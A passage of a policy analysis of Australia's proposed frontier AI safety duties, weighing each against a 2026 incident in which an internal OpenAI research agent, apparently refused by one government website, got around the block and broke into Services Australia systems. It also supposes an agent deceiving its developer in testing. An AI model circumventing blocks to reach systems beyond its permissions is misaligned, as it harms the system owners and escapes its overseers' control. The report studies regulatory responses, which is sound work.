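If the duties had been law in June, the security controls would have had the best chance of preventing the breach. A company that restricts what an internal agent can reach on the internet, or uses software to detect attempts to get around a block, can stop the agent before it does damage. Whether the duty would have led OpenAI to do this depends on how strictly the regulator defined adequate controls. The agent was running without the usual safeguards, so a rule that covered only released products would not have applied to it. The announced duty also covers development, which is an advantage over the EU's act, with its disputed exemption for research and testing. The bill will need to cover development explicitly, including work that a company does overseas.

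The duty to reduce risks would have made OpenAI consider beforehand what a research agent might do when a website refused its request. The problem was foreseeable, and PM&C noted that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago". But a company can write down a risk and take a precaution that doesn't work, so the duty would have helped only if somebody had checked the precaution.

Independent assessment is a way of checking, but its timing would have mattered. Outside testers usually see a model shortly before release. That would have been too late for this model, and they might never have seen it, because OpenAI didn't plan to sell it in that form. An assessor would have needed access to models in internal use, and would also have had to test whether those models stay within their permissions during long tasks.

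The reporting duty would have made the most certain difference. If it had set the same five-day deadline as the EU's code of practice does for serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI would have had to report by about 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. The report would presumably have gone to a regulator expecting such reports rather than to a public mailbox, so the Prime Minister's office might have known within a day. The duty wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days unless the law had also required companies to monitor their agents as they run.

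The wording of this duty could matter as much as the deadline. The duty covers "cybersecurity incidents" in So's description, while EconoTimes mentions incidents in general. The Medicare breach fits either description. But if an agent deceived its developer in a test without entering anyone else's computer, a company could argue that this was not a cybersecurity incident. The review's wording would cover such a case because it expressly includes misaligned behaviour.

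Publishing a safety framework would probably have changed nothing, since California had required OpenAI to publish one since January 2026 and the breach still happened. An Australian regulator could punish the company for ignoring its own framework, but only if the framework contained a relevant promise. The duty to keep up with new standards wouldn't have helped in June either, but the regulator could have used it afterwards to tighten the rules on internal agents without waiting for Parliament.

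None of the six duties applies to the victim. The agent failed at the Institute of Health and Welfare and then succeeded at Services Australia, so an ordinary improvement to one website might have prevented the incident. Replacing old technology and keeping fewer systems connected to the internet, as PM&C advises, also works against human hackers and companies that ignore Australian law.

### Compared with the ten guardrails

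The November duties take up some of the 2024 guardrails and drop others:

| November 2026 duty | Nearest 2024 guardrail | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | 3, data governance and security | No stated duty to check the quality of training data |
| Risk reduction | 2, risk management | Covers only serious risks from frontier models |
| Incident reports | 8, sharing information | Reports go to the government |
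| Independent assessment | 10, conformity assessment | Self-assessment no longer seems to be an option |
| Published framework | 1, accountability | Focuses on safety and security |
| Updated standards | None | New |

Risk reduction and independent assessment partly preserve the fourth guardrail, testing. The guardrails on human oversight, informing people, complaints and detailed records have no clear equivalent.

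The biggest difference is who has to comply. The guardrails would have applied to every developer of a general-purpose model, however small, and to every organisation that used AI for a high-risk purpose. The new duties apply only to a few very large companies, so they do nothing for a job applicant rejected by a retailer's software.

For the Medicare breach, however, the narrower plan is stronger. Guardrail 8 would have required deployers to report incidents to developers, but none of the ten guardrails clearly required a developer to tell the government that its model had broken into a system. OpenAI's three-month silence might still have been legal if the guardrails had become law in 2025. The claim that dropping them caused the government's embarrassment is therefore only partly right. The guardrails on risk management and testing might have made the breach less likely, but the government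 wouldn't have learned of it any sooner.

### The "failure to prevent" offence

The review also recommended that agencies consider changing the criminal law. One option is to apply criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which could cover a company that deliberately hides a breach. The other is a new offence for a company that develops a model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that the model then causes. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes this as a world first.

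The structure of the offence is less novel. Since 2024 an Australian company has been guilty of an offence if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone in head office knew about the bribe. Good Ancestors pointed out in 2025 that when an AI agent breaks in by itself, nobody has the guilty mind that a serious crime normally requires. An AI version of the bribery offence would solve that problem. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

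The offence might not have led to a conviction in the Medicare case. Prosecutors could have pointed to the missing safeguards, but they would also have had to show harm, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. A court would have had to decide whether taking aggregated statistics from a government website was harmful enough. If Parliament defined harm to include any unauthorised access, the offence would cover this case but also many trivial ones.

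The offence could also work against the reporting duty. PM&C wants Australia's approach to rest on close cooperation with AI companies, as it already does in cybersecurity. But a company that reports harm done by its agent may be giving prosecutors the evidence against it, so its lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. Parliament could reduce the problem by limiting how prosecutors may use reports that are made promptly, or by lowering the penalty for companies that make them. Aviation regulators have long faced a similar choice, and many protect pilots who report their own honest mistakes.

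Parliament would also have to decide whether meeting the six duties gave a company a complete defence. On Shavell's reasoning, meeting them should count only as evidence in the company's favour, because the company would then still have to think about dangers that the regulator had missed.

### An incident-driven plan for future risks

The breach didn't cause the government to regulate AI. Albanese had promised mandatory standards on 15 July, eight weeks before OpenAI's email, and Charlton was already talking about frontier risks that month. Other incidents were adding to the pressure. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) mentions a string of hacks involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

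But the July plan contained nothing like the six duties. Ministers announced them 52 days after the Prime Minister's office heard of the breach, on the day they released the review's recommendations, and Albanese explained them by saying the incident "can't be allowed to happen again". The breach is probably why frontier safety became part of the bill instead of being left to the AI Safety Institute. That part of the plan is incident-driven but also prospective, because the duties would apply even to a company whose models have never done any harm. It still isn't a general AI act, since most businesses that build or use AI would have no new duties under it.

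Romano warns that politicians legislating in a crisis reach for proposals somebody else has already prepared, which fits this case fairly well. The first five duties all have counterparts in the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. This borrowing has some advantages. The companies concerned already have to do much of this in Europe, so the extra cost should be low and they have little reason to leave Australia. But Australia also risks borrowing the faults, most obviously the uncertainty about models still in development.

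Coffee's warning that laws weaken once the public loses interest may prove more relevant. The government announced the duties while the breach was in the news, but Parliament won't debate them until 2027. The same bill will also include energy rules for data centres and copyright protection for artists, both of which have powerful opponents. Canada's privacy reforms failed because they were attached to an AI act, and Australia's safety duties could similarly stall because of a copyright dispute. A short separate bill on incident reporting would be safer and could probably pass sooner.

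### Who would do the testing

OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the legislation, which is less of a concession than it sounds because a company can influence a law a good deal by helping to write it. In the opinion piece *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible*, Stark (2026) compared the plan with Australia's policy on social media companies and asked whether it could work.

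The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the assessments and how anyone would know they were capable. Officials have said that the AI Safety Institute will assess the models. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. If six companies each released four models a year, and the institute spent its entire budget on testing them, it would have roughly A$310,000 per model. That might pay for a small team for a few months or a lot of computing time, but hardly both. The testing would also leave no money for the institute's other work, such as advising regulators.

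The institute could concentrate on the most capable models and share the work with similar institutes abroad. The government could charge developers for the tests, as it charges medicine companies to assess their products. But the institute belongs to the industry department, which promotes AI, so "independent" means independent of the developer but not of the government.

Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, So reported. She wants more companies to train models in Australia, and sees the country's copyright licensing arrangements as the main obstacle. The review made a similar argument about leverage, and recommended encouraging frontier firms to do research and training in Australia. A company with a data centre in Sydney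 has more to lose than one with only customers there. But the investment also gives the company leverage, because a government that has spent years attracting A$25 billion will hesitate to fine the investor.

### How much power the state would have

Strong powers over frontier companies also carry risks. A regulator that can inspect unreleased models will learn commercial secrets and, in some cases, how to attack computer systems. The government also wants AI for defence, so its agencies may be tempted to use what the inspectors find, or to keep a software flaw secret so they can exploit it. A law could limit this by restricting who may see the inspection results and how they may use them.

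As announced, the plan is milder than the American arrangement. None of the six duties requires approval before release, and companies would be able to read the act. The last duty needs the most scrutiny because it obliges companies to follow standards that don't exist yet. If the act sets no limits on those standards, a later government could use them to introduce licensing, or to require models to avoid certain political subjects, without a new vote in Parliament on the principle. Members could try to disallow such a rule, but it would be better for the act to limit the standards to safety and security and to let companies appeal to a court or tribunal.

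The handling of the breach is a reason to want such limits. The government was the victim, ran the investigation, withheld the report at first and is now writing the law. The public knows about the nine-day delay because Western Australian senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and a minister tabled them on 23 November. If the regulator had to publish the incidents reported to it, after allowing time to fix any weakness, people could judge the government's performance as well as the companies'.

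### The parliamentary committee

The Coalition, which had praised the lack of an AI act the previous December, proposed a parliamentary inquiry into AI, and the government backed it in August. *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026) called the inquiry the opposition's initiative. Members of both houses were to examine, among other things, whether existing laws were adequate (Clayton Utz, *From patchwork to playbook*).

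The committee reported about a week before its deadline of 30 November and made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes the report as ranging from copyright payments to a new safety regulator, with a brief mention of small businesses. Technology executives interviewed for Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the report a solid start, provided somebody acts on it. Charlie Farah of Qlik, a data analytics company, particularly welcomed its attention to how organisations manage their data.

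The committee had only three months to study a broad subject, and the government announced its regulator two weeks before the committee finished. The report may still influence the bill, which the government had not introduced by early December. But the committee's recommendations don't bind ministers, who took about 16 months to respond to the last parliamentary report on AI. At that pace, they would respond to this one in March 2028, about a year after they hope to have the standards in law.
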